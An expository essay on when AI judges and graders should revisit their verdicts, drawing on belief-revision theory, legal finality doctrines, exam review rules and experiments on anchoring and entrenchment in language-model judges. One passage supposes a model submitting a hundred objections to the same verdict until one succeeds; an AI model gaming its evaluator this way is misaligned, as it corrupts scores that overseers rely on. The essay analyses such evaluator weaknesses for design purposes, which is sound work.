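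The most controversial of AGM's basic rules for revision is Success, which requires an agent to accept every new claim it revises by. A judge that took "this proof is sound" as the new claim would give in to every objection. The judge could instead record the input as "the author says this proof is sound", which it can safely accept. It could also be allowed to reject inputs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to do this. In screened revision, the agent has core beliefs and rejects any claim that contradicts them. In credibility-limited revision, it accepts only claims from a set it counts as credible. Selective revision lets it accept part of a claim, which a judge needs to do when an objector correctly shows that a cited error doesn't exist but wrongly concludes that the proof is sound.

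Two agents can hold the same beliefs but respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a bill and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob believes that Smith will vote for the bill if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party is against the bill, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob doesn't. A grader that stores only "fail" is like Abe, but if it also stores the reason, such as "step 3 divides by zero", it can identify which discovery should reopen the verdict.

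Original AGM handles lost reasons badly because of Recovery, its most debated rule. Under Recovery, removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the beliefs that were lost with it. For example, a grader might find errors in steps 2 and 5 of a proof, then learn that its copy was garbled and stop believing that the proof contains any error. If a reliable checker then reports that there is an error somewhere in the proof, Recovery restores the beliefs about steps 2 and 5, even though the garbled copy was the only reason for them. The encyclopedia gives the similar example of someone who learns about Cleopatra's children from a book that turns out to be a novel.

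Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further, arguing that no theory based only on an agent's beliefs and their logical relations can work, because revision must consider the arguments behind the beliefs. Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, argue that the logic of rational revision is much weaker than most theorists suppose. AGM is therefore more useful to a designer as a list of possible moves than as a set of rules every judge must follow.

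### When the reasons are gone

In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) treats explicit belief as mostly all-or-nothing because updating by probability is impractical. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, explains that such updating requires prior probabilities for an enormous number of combinations of claims. Thirty yes-or-no claims have more than a billion combinations.

Harman's rules are meant for reasoners with limited memory. Such reasoners should resolve a problem with the smallest possible change, measured by how many explicit beliefs they add and drop. They should also not give up a belief that they could immediately and rationally reinstate. This second rule matters when the stated reason for a verdict turns out to be wrong. If a grader cited an imaginary error in step 2 but can plainly see a real one in step 5, it should correct the explanation and keep the "fail".

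Harman's most contested claim is that people should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad. People rarely remember why they came to believe something, so a rule that they must drop every belief whose justification they have forgotten would leave them with very few beliefs.

Feldman thinks this is too permissive. He no longer remembers how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he has a current reason to keep the belief because he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are generally right. He has no such reason to believe that next Sunday will be sunny, so he thinks that belief is unjustified if he has also lost any meteorological evidence for it.

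Feldman's answer fits well with Bayes' rule. If a grader's reasons are lost but its verdicts on similar work are right 80% of the time, the odds are still 4 to 1 that the recorded verdict is right. Schwarz's *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* defends keeping beliefs that better evidence once supported, even if the remaining evidence no longer does, because dropping them would foreseeably make the agent less accurate. A judge that first read a full transcript and now has only a summary should therefore give its earlier verdict some weight.

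*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that people should give up a belief after learning that the evidence for it was discredited. Harman's theory seems to excuse those who keep the belief, but the article argues that they fail even by his standard, because they have positive grounds for thinking their reasons were bad. A grader that relied on an answer key is in the same position once it learns that the key was wrong.

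Machines don't have to lose track of the reasons for their conclusions. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) defends programs that record which beliefs support which others. Such a program keeps a conclusion as long as at least one independent line of support remains, and otherwise drops it. Peter Gärdenfors, who helped develop AGM, had objected that keeping such records takes more effort than it is worth. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analyzed how much effort it takes, and that when the reasons are simple in form, the time to update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved.

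Doyle also shows how to build Harman's conservatism into such a program by giving each belief a default reason that holds unless someone has directly challenged the belief. That default would be risky for an AI judge, because an objector could remove a verdict's support just by objecting. A safer default would fail only after a challenge has passed a check.

### Testing language models for entrenchment

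The martingale property gives a way to test a model's reasoning without knowing the right answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured a model's belief before and after each step of reasoning and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = β₁ × prior belief + β₀ + error

The estimate of β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the prior belief doesn't predict the change, so β₁ is zero. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for instance, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises on average by 0.05 more per step than one that starts at 0.4.

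They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The last task is close to the work of an AI judge. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief after each step. Its estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems.

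With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average size of the scores was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Telling the models to be critical of their own prior opinions made little difference. The average across all tasks was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

In a pooled analysis, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but the results differ by task. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review, with no special instructions, four of the six models scored higher in debate than in step-by-step reasoning. Designers therefore can't rely on debate to make reviewers less entrenched.

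Forecasts were less accurate when scores were higher. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% when the score was near zero, and worse when it was about 0.04. He and colleagues found no such link in paper review, which they attribute to noise in the acceptance decisions.

The score reflects poor calibration as well as poor updating. If a model says 60% about claims that are nearly always true and 40% about claims that are nearly always false, good reasoning will push those beliefs apart and produce a positive score. The score also can't detect a judge that never changes its beliefs, because zero change gives a score of zero, the same as a perfect Bayesian's. Detecting that stubbornness requires cases in which the judge receives good evidence that its verdict is wrong.

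Akke and colleagues applied the test in September 2026 to models that receive new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results and chose again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed each ingredient belonged to the best combination.

They first had to correct a bias in the score. If a reading of the prior belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, so noise alone makes beliefs appear to swing back. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the original formula gave a score of −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction. Akke and colleagues used the reading before the current one, whose error is unrelated to the later errors:

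corrected score = Cov(change, previous belief) ÷ Cov(current belief, previous belief)

This gave 0.002 for the rational agent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The bias pushes scores downwards, so this kind of noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

They added a second test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. When the grader consults the 90% checker, for example, the expected squared movement of its belief p and the expected fall in its uncertainty, p(1 − p), are both about 0.085. If an agent's beliefs move more than this on average, it is changing its mind more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

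In both tests, the models overreacted at every step, whether or not they knew the chemistry behind the task. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. He and colleagues found the opposite, but their models were mostly reasoning about material they already had, whereas these were receiving new measurements. A model that becomes more attached to its view when it thinks alone may still revise that view too much when given new evidence.

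## When courts and examiners reopen their own decisions

If all errors are equally bad, Bayes' rule favours reversing a verdict as soon as the opposite verdict becomes more likely. That treats the reversal itself as free. In court it rarely is, because people spend money and make plans on the strength of a decision. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, C the extra cost of changing a decision, and p the probability that the present one is wrong, after counting the decision itself as evidence. Keeping it has an expected cost of pL, and reversing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L + C. Reversal therefore pays only when

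p > ½ + C ÷ 2L

If changing a decision does no harm in itself, the threshold for changing it is 50%. The threshold is 60% if the change does a fifth as much harm as an error, and 90% if it does four fifths as much. If the change does as much harm as the error, even certainty isn't enough. Courts don't calculate like this, but most of their rules on reopening raise the threshold, usually because reopening does some kind of harm. None of these rules governs AI judges, so the comparisons that follow are arguments, not statements of law.

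### Law of the case

When an American court has decided a legal question, it normally follows that decision in later stages of the same lawsuit, a practice lawyers call "law of the case". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic statement of how far it goes in *Messenger v. Anderson* (1912), a dispute over land in Toledo, Ohio.

The plaintiff claimed the land under his grandfather's will. A federal appeals court first held that his father had owned it only for life, so nothing the father signed could take it from the plaintiff. Ohio's courts then read the same will differently, in a case between the same parties about other plots. The federal court kept to its first reading because it thought "law of the case" required it to. The Supreme Court reversed. Holmes wrote that the phrase "law of the case" describes courts' general practice of standing by their earlier rulings, "not a limit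 to their power", and added that Ohio's reading was correct.

The Supreme Court's *Arizona v. California* (1983) repeats the point and gives the best-known exception. A court may depart from its earlier holding if convinced the holding is clearly erroneous and would cause a manifest injustice.

Five years later, in *Christianson v. Colt* (1988), the Supreme Court dealt with two appeals courts that each insisted the other should hear a case. It was an antitrust suit that also raised questions of patent law. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, sent the appeal to the Seventh Circuit, which sent it back. The Federal Circuit still thought the Seventh Circuit was clearly wrong, but decided the appeal anyway "in the interest of justice". The Supreme Court threw out that decision and ordered the case back to the Seventh Circuit.

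To prevent more of this "jurisdictional ping-pong", the Court told appeals courts to follow law of the case strictly. A court always has the power to revisit its own ruling or that of a court of equal rank, but it should be reluctant to do so without extraordinary circumstances. If the court receiving a transferred case finds the transfer plausible, it should accept the transfer, even if it would have decided otherwise. The Court reasoned that close questions never have clearly correct answers, so courts that reopened them whenever they disagreed could keep doing so forever. The Court also treated the Federal Circuit's first transfer as law of the case because that court had decided the question, even though it had not explained its decision.

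Lower courts usually recognise three exceptions to the law-of-the-case doctrine. The Fifth Circuit lists substantially different evidence at a later trial, a contrary decision by a controlling authority, and clear error that would cause a manifest injustice. For the last exception, the D.C. Circuit says a court must be convinced both that it was wrong and that keeping the ruling would cause a grave injustice, in a passage quoted by a later opinion on Justia. Questions of fact are easier to reopen, at least in Michigan. According to the Michigan Courts' *Doctrines of Collateral Estoppel, Res Judicata and Law of the Case*, the state's highest court ruled in 2025 that the doctrine doesn't stop a trial court from revisiting a factual question when a party presents new evidence.

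Letting a plausible decision stand makes sense when two courts are equally reliable. If they disagree, the first is as likely to be wrong as right, and the same is true of two conflicting runs of one AI judge. Any disruption from changing the decision is then a reason to leave it alone. But this rule gives the first decision an advantage just for coming first. Courts accept that because a third opinion would take months. An AI judge's operator can often get nine more opinions in a minute, and a majority vote over a number of runs fixed in advance is a better tie-breaker than the order in which the verdicts arrived. Deferring to a plausible verdict makes sense again when the next opinion is expensive, for instance because it must come from a human mathematician.

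The "clear error" standard transfers even less well. Suppose a grader looks again at a mark that nobody has used yet and concludes, after weighing everything, that the mark is 70% likely to be wrong. If it keeps such marks because 70% falls short of "clear", it will keep seven wrong marks for every three right ones. A court might accept that to avoid upsetting arrangements people have made based on its decisions, but the grader has no such reason.

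### Other ways a decision can bind

Law of the case applies within one lawsuit. Res judicata, Latin for "a matter decided", applies after the lawsuit ends and stops the same parties from suing over the same claim again. Collateral estoppel is a related rule that stops them from contesting an issue a court has already settled between them. The Supreme Court's *Southern Ry Co v. Clift* (1922) describes the difference between law of the case and res judicata as one between "power" and "submission". Under law of the case a court may still change its ruling, whereas res judicata compels the result.

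The difference between res judicata and law of the case decided *Arizona v. California*. In 1964 the Supreme Court divided the lower Colorado River among several states and gave five Indian reservations enough water for their irrigable land. The tribes and the federal government later asked for more, because the government had left some of that land out of its original claim. The 1964 decree let the Court modify it at any time, so strict res judicata didn't apply. The official appointed to hear the evidence therefore applied law of the case and recommended the increase.

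The Supreme Court refused most of the request. The majority reasoned that law of the case was made for lawsuits still in progress and was too weak to protect a finished decree. The Court would reopen the decree only for changed circumstances or unforeseen issues, and nobody had shown either for the omitted land. It did grant water for land that other courts had since placed inside the reservations, because the 1964 decree had expressly left those boundaries open. Three justices dissented on the omitted land and thought the balance of hardship clearly favoured the tribes.

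The majority gave several reasons for finality. It spares opponents the expense and annoyance of repeated lawsuits, saves the courts' resources and lets people rely on decisions. Cities and irrigation projects had planned around the 1964 figures, and in a dry year any extra water for one user would come from another. The states had also said they would ask the Court to reconsider the standard behind the whole allocation if it reopened the acreage. But the Court refused to make finality depend on proof that anyone had relied on the decree. If a decision were final only when changing it would be unfair, nobody could know in advance whether it was final.

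Reliance is a good reason for an AI judge to let a verdict stand only if someone has relied on it. An operator can often check this, since a program's logs may record whether a mark was used in a published ranking, in a training step or not at all. Landowners can't look up all the plans their neighbours have based on a water decree, which is one reason a firm rule against reopening decisions suits courts better than grading systems.

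The ease of rerunning an AI judge also weakens another of the Court's arguments. Better irrigation technology had made more land irrigable, but the Court held that this alone could not justify a recalculation, because technology would keep improving and the decree would never be final. By the same logic, the release of a better model should never reopen an old verdict. However, the MathArena team could rerun its new judge on all its earlier final-answer tests without depriving anyone of a resource, whereas recalculating water rights would have taken water from other users.

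Precedent makes a court follow a legal rule from an earlier case even when the parties are new. Robins Kaplan's *Because Someone Said So, That's Why* (2015) quotes appeals courts to show that a federal trial court's decision does not set precedent. The decision may settle a matter conclusively for the parties, but no other judge has to follow it. An AI judge likewise needs to separate whether a verdict stands from whether it guides later cases. If an operator decides that a wrong "fail" on the proof for 6 must stand because a ranking is closed, that is no reason for the judge to fail the next proof that uses the same argument.

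Since *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944), the Court of Appeal in England has generally had to follow its own earlier decisions, but it need not follow one made per incuriam, "through lack of care". This normally means that the earlier court didn't know of a statute or binding decision that would have changed the result. Bad reasoning alone isn't enough. This exception suits AI judges unusually well, because an operator can often check the log to see whether the judge's input contained the clause that decides the case. If it didn't, the verdict deserves little deference, however careful the reasoning was.

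An appeal gives the question to a higher court, which doesn't have to defer to law of the case. Holmes noted that the Supreme Court was free to decide for itself, and the Court repeated in *Christianson* that a lower court can't protect a ruling from review by sticking to it. A fresh run of the same model is more like a second ruling by a court of equal rank than an appeal. Review by a stronger model or a human expert is closer to an appeal, provided the reviewer is more accurate on the kind of case in dispute.

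### Rules that tighten as a case ends

In the United States, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure make a decision harder to reopen as it becomes more final.

| When | Rule | Time limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before final judgment | 54(b) | Any time until final judgment | No fixed list; law of the case guides the court |
| Just after judgment | 59(e) | 28 days, with no extension | Manifest error or newly discovered evidence |
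| Later | 60(b)(1)–(3) | A reasonable time, and at most one year | Mistake or excusable neglect; new evidence; fraud |
| Later | 60(b)(4)–(5) | A reasonable time | The judgment is void, satisfied, rests on a judgment since reversed, or is no longer fair to apply |
| Later | 60(b)(6) | A reasonable time | Any other reason, but only in extraordinary circumstances |

Under Rule 54(b), a court may revise a ruling that settles only part of a case at any time before it enters judgment on the whole. Michigan has a similar rule, and the Michigan Courts' *Revisiting a Judgment In Actions Involving Multiple Claims or Multiple Parties* quotes a decision allowing a court to revisit an issue even when the party asking offers nothing new. Courts have this freedom because the case is still open, so correcting an error at that stage takes less work than correcting it on appeal.

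Rule 59(e) gives the losing side 28 days to point out mistakes in a judgment. The Supreme Court's *Banister v. Davis* (2020) describes the rule's purpose as letting a trial court fix its own errors immediately after deciding. According to the summary of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, the court can reverse a mistaken judgment or clarify its reasoning, and either may make an appeal unnecessary. A timely motion suspends the judgment's finality, so there is only one final judgment to appeal.

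Courts won't reopen a judgment to consider arguments or evidence that a party could have presented before it. The Fifth Circuit, in an opinion on FindLaw, requires a manifest error of law or fact, or newly discovered evidence. This restriction makes both sides present their whole case the first time. Without it, a litigant could hold back an argument, see how the case went, and then ask for another decision.

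A court can fairly refuse a late argument from a party that had a full opportunity to make it earlier. With most AI judges, this reason doesn't apply to a model's first objection, because the model has had no earlier chance to respond to the verdict. The model that proved that 6 divides n³ − n could not respond to the grader's complaint about even numbers and multiples of 3 until the grader had failed the proof. If the operator barred arguments that the model "could have made earlier", the model would have to anticipate every mistake a grader might make and answer them all in its proof. The bar becomes reasonable at the second objection, because a model that raises an argument it could have made in its first reply is in much the same position as the litigant.

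Rule 60(b), as reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*, also requires that new evidence be something the party could not, with reasonable diligence, have discovered in time to ask for a new trial. Without this requirement, a careful party would suffer for its opponent's careless delay. But where there is no opponent, as when a grader marks one proof against a rubric, ignoring a valid counterexample because its author should have found it sooner only makes the mark less accurate.

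### Known errors that stay

The Supreme Court's *Kemp v. United States* (2022) shows how strict the time limits can be. Dexter Kemp, a federal prisoner, asked a trial court in April 2015 to vacate his sentence. The court dismissed the request as late, and he didn't appeal. In June 2018 he argued that the court had miscounted, because his filing period began only in May 2014, when his co-defendants' requests for rehearing failed. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that the 2015 request had been on time but still refused to reopen the case, because a judge's mistake falls under Rule 60(b)(1) and Kemp had missed that rule's one-year limit.

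The Supreme Court affirmed, holding that "mistake" in Rule 60(b)(1) includes a judge's errors of law. It rejected the government's narrower reading, which would have covered only obvious errors. The broader reading widens the ground for reopening but also subjects every such error to the one-year limit. Kemp had tried to use the catch-all in Rule 60(b)(6), which has no fixed time limit, but that is available only when none of the other grounds applies.

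Under the formula, a deadline makes sense if the harm from changing a judgment keeps growing until it outweighs any likely benefit. This can happen with an AI judge's marks too. A company may have chosen a model because of a ranking, and a learning algorithm may have taken thousands of steps since it used a bad reward. But a known error in a published benchmark also does more harm the longer it stays, because new readers keep relying on it. The benchmark's operator should correct the score, or at least label it as wrong, however old the mistake is.

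A party using the catch-all must show extraordinary circumstances, and the Supreme Court kept that standard strict in *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (2025). Victims of Hamas attacks and their families had sued a bank for allegedly helping the attackers. The trial court dismissed the case after they repeatedly declined to add facts to their complaint. An appeals court found that the trial judge had held the complaint to too high a legal standard but that it failed even under the correct one. The plaintiffs then asked to reopen the case to add facts that would meet the correct standard.

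The appeals court told the trial court to balance finality against the generous rule that applies to amendments before trial. The Supreme Court rejected this and held that a party must meet the strict standard for reopening before the generous rule applies. The Court also approved the trial judge's view that the clarified standard was not an extraordinary circumstance and that the plaintiffs' deliberate choices counted against them.

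The Court drew on two cases about men who had lost their American citizenship. In the first, from 1949, the man had been in jail, ill, without a lawyer and facing serious criminal charges when a lower court ruled against him by default. The Court reopened his case. In the second, a year later, the man had chosen not to appeal, partly because of the expense, and the Court refused to reopen his case. It explained that litigation must end someday and that "free, calculated, deliberate choices" don't earn relief.

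Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result in *BLOM* but objected to penalizing the plaintiffs for choosing to appeal. They had not abandoned the case, she wrote, and a rule that punished them for appealing would discourage others from testing a doubtful standard. A developer could make the same complaint if it disputes an AI judge's reading of the rubric instead of rewriting the output to suit that reading. If the developer turns out to be right, the fact that it argued is a poor reason to deny a new verdict.

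*BLOM* also separates the question of whether there is a good enough reason to reopen a verdict from the question of what the new verdict should be. An AI judge can easily confuse the two. Separating them saves effort when a full hearing is expensive, but an AI judge that can recheck a short proof for a fraction of a cent gains little from first deciding whether to do so, unless the recheck is likely to introduce errors.

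### Changing one's mind before the order is sealed

An English court's decision becomes final when the court seals the written order. In *Re L and B* (2013), a family judge had to decide which parent had injured a child. In December 2011 she announced that it was the father. In February 2012, before the court had sealed the December order, she issued a written judgment saying that she could not tell which parent was responsible. She had changed her mind without any new evidence, after reconsidering what she had already heard.

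The UK Supreme Court upheld the change. An older line of cases had required exceptional circumstances, but Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, said that the aim was to deal with the case justly and that a carefully considered change of mind could be enough. She also took into account whether anyone had acted on the first decision to their detriment.

Nine years later, in *AIC v FAAN* (2022), the same court made clear that this didn't make an unsealed order provisional. A company had won an arbitration award against Nigeria's airports authority. The authority repeatedly failed to provide a bank guarantee, so a judge gave the company permission to enforce the award. The authority then produced the guarantee before the order was sealed, and the judge reopened her decision. The Supreme Court said that a judge needn't find exceptional circumstances to reopen a decision, but must give finality heavy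 weight from the start and reopen only if the reasons for doing so outweigh it.

The nearest equivalent to sealing an AI judge's verdict is arguably the moment when a person or program acts on it. When the judge permits a coding agent to run a command, the agent can act within a second, and reversing the approval afterwards won't restore a deleted folder. But a denial leaves everything as it was, so an operator can keep denials open to correction long after approvals have become final.

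English courts give weight to finality even before an order is sealed, but that much weight seems excessive for a mark that nobody has seen. Finality mainly lets the winner stop worrying and keeps the loser from treating the announcement as the start of another round of argument, and neither purpose applies until someone learns of the verdict.

*Re L and B* should also be applied to AI judges with caution because the judge in that case had thought for two more months before the second decision, which is why it deserved more trust than the first. A rerun of an AI judge uses the same amount of computation as the first run, and its verdict may differ only because of random sampling, so the change is not a considered change of mind in Lady Hale's sense. A second look that reasons where the first didn't, or that checks each step of a proof separately, is much closer to one.

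### One reasonable mark for another

Examiners work more like an AI judge than courts do, because they mark large numbers of answers against written criteria. Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, lets schools ask for a review of the marking of GCSEs and A levels, the main exams at 16 and 18. Since 2016, its rules have allowed a reviewer to change a mark only to correct a marking error, meaning a mark that no examiner could reasonably have given for that answer under the mark scheme. Such errors include adding up the marks wrongly, ignoring the mark scheme and making an unreasonable academic judgement. But if 6 and 7 are both reasonable marks for an essay, a reviewer who would have given 7 must leave a 6 unchanged.

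Ofqual's reason is fairness to students who don't ask for a review. Suppose every examiner is equally likely to give an essay 6 or 7, and reviewers simply mark it again. A student who asks for a review after every 6 will end up with a 7 three quarters of the time and average 6.75, while a student who never asks will average 6.5 for work of the same quality. Schools with more money for review fees would gain the most.

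This reason applies fully to AI judges. If one developer disputes every low score and another disputes none, the first will rise in the ranking without producing better work. Ofqual's rule prevents students from getting a second draw by challenging a mark, but it leaves the luck of the first mark in place. An AI judge is cheap enough to mark everybody's work several times and use the average, which exam boards can't afford to do. Both students in the example would then expect 6.5, and their results would depend less on the luck of a single mark.

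When there aren't enough resources to average everything, Ofqual's distinction between a marking error and a second opinion is worth keeping. The reviewer should ask whether the original mark could reasonably have been given, not what mark it would give itself. A rubric that requires every step of a proof to follow normally allows only one reasonable verdict, so the grader that failed the sound proof for 6 made a marking error. For a helpfulness score out of 10, changing a 6 to a 7 is usually just a second opinion.

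An operator might try to find the range of reasonable marks by running a fresh judge 50 times on the same work. If the original mark never appears, it may well be wrong. A mark that does appear can still be wrong, because reruns repeat the judge's consistent biases.

### Repeat attempts and reputation

Courts also worry that a losing party will keep asking until someone agrees. According to a Justice Department brief, the D.C. Circuit thought the law-of-the-case doctrine particularly appropriate in one case because a party was trying to "'forum shop' for a second opinion" from another court. vLex's *Erie Conduit Corp. v. Metropolitan Asphalt Paving Association* quotes a 1964 ruling that litigants who have fought for a decision once should not have to fight for it again, nor be allowed to without good reason.

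Unlike most of the other reasons for finality, this one gets stronger when reconsideration is easy. A litigant must pay a lawyer for each attempt, which deters many hopeless ones even without a rule limiting them. A model can write a hundred objections to the same verdict with little effort. If each of a hundred bad objections independently had a 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. An AI judge can therefore be more willing than a court to consider a first objection, but its operator needs a stricter limit on how many may follow.

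The concern for reputation is harder to apply to an AI judge. In *Christianson*, the Supreme Court feared that endless disputes between courts would undermine public confidence in the judiciary. An AI judge has no reputation to lose, though the company that publishes its scores does. This is partly an advantage, because concern for reputation can make human judges slow to admit mistakes. But it also makes them hesitate before contradicting themselves in public, and nothing comparable keeps a model from reversing itself fifty times in an afternoon. The operator has to supply that restraint by recording every reversal and checking a sample against the correct answers.

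## What happens when the judge can see its earlier verdict

An AI judge can see its earlier verdict only if that verdict is in its prompt, which it often is. A program that sends drafts back for revision may attach the last score to each new draft. A second model may receive the label that a first one assigned. When a judge answers a follow-up question in the same conversation, the prompt includes its earlier verdict. To measure how seeing an earlier verdict affects the new one, researchers give a model the same case with and without the earlier verdict and compare the results.

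### Random scores

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison with meaningless scores. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models graded each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The researchers tested each model under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The text itself stayed the same in all three. With four temperature settings and 100 calls for each combination, this came to 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

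Seven of the eight models gave lower scores under the third condition than under the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.41. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B each dropped by about a quarter of a point, while Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B dropped by less than a tenth. The eighth model, Llama 3.1 8B, dropped by 0.01, which could easily be chance. Because many of the texts were close to the pass mark, modest shifts changed many verdicts. Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The average drop was only 0.05 points for code review but about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

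Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

The models' scores did not always track the prior score. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score. A judge that used the prior score as evidence should behave more like GPT-4.1 did on the summary, since a 1.0 suggests a much worse text than a 3.9 does.

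The third prompt added both the score and the attempt number, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The prompts also didn't reveal that the scores were random. A genuine score of 2 for an earlier draft would be some evidence about the next one, so a small drop would have been reasonable. But a judge that can see the last score won't grade each draft on its own merits, even if the operator wants it to.

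### Wrong labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier built on Llama 3 8B had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly.

Of the 222 messages the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 labeled 48 (21.6%) correctly when it couldn't see the classifier's label and 25 (11.3%) when it could. When GPT-4.1 was told only that this was a re-evaluation, it got 23.0% right, about the same as when the label was hidden. It made the same error as the classifier on 82% of the messages when it could see the label and on 66% when it couldn't, so most of the errors would have survived without any anchoring.

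For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly when shown no label. A few of those 17 verdicts might have changed on an ordinary rerun, although GPT-4.1 ran at temperature zero.

Adding an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step before deciding, or one to disregard prior scores and other metadata, had mixed results with GPT-4.1. Each cell in the table gives the result without the earlier verdict, then with it.

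| Test | No extra instruction | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on one summary | 4.25 → 3.82 | 4.46 → 3.83 | 4.50 → 4.04 |
| Classifier errors corrected | 21.6% → 11.3% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 29.7% → 22.5% |
| Accuracy on the other 219 messages | 76.3% → 68.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

On the summary, neither instruction reduced the drop, and step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The warning stopped GPT-4.1's score from depending on how high the prior score was, but the score still fell by about as much as it did without the warning.

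The warning worked better on the messages. Accuracy on the 219 didn't fall, and GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on only 7 of the 163 messages it had judged correctly without seeing a label. With step-by-step reasoning, it switched on 20 of 149, which isn't clearly different from the result with no instruction. Step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4.1 disagree with the classifier more often even when it saw no label, so it corrected more of the classifier's errors but got more of the other messages wrong. Operators would have to test either instruction on their own task before relying on it, especially because the summary result comes from a single text.

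### Hiding a model's first answer

GPT-4.1 hadn't produced any of the labels in that experiment. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model sticks to its own earlier answer. A model has no memory of its first answer if that answer isn't in the prompt, so the researchers could record the answer, remove it and ask again, which wouldn't work with people because they can't forget an answer on request.

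Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, answered questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and got about three quarters of them right. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. A second prompt then either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. This advice could agree with Gemma's first answer, oppose it or be blank. Because the researchers made up the advice, they could try every combination on the same 2,000 questions.

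Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see that answer and 13.1% when it could. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The averages imply that when the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers, which is the ordinary rate for a rerun. When it could see its first answer, it never changed it without opposing advice. Asking a judge again in the same conversation can therefore hide how unstable its verdict is, even though it looks like a rerun.

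Keeping the first answer in those cases does little harm to accuracy, because two conflicting runs are equally likely to be right. The larger problem is overconfidence. With blank advice, Gemma's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when its first answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high when that answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people who come to think better of an option because they chose it.

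To test whether Gemma was simply copying its first answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even, an easy task, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying. The bias remained when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training can't fully explain it either. The bias disappeared only when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones.

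### Too much weight on opposing advice

Gemma, which kept its answers too often when it could see them, also followed advice too readily. By Bayes' rule, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than Gemma's confidence in its own answer, so an adviser with 50% accuracy should never change the answer. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden, such an adviser usually changed it unless Gemma had been more than about 77% confident. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

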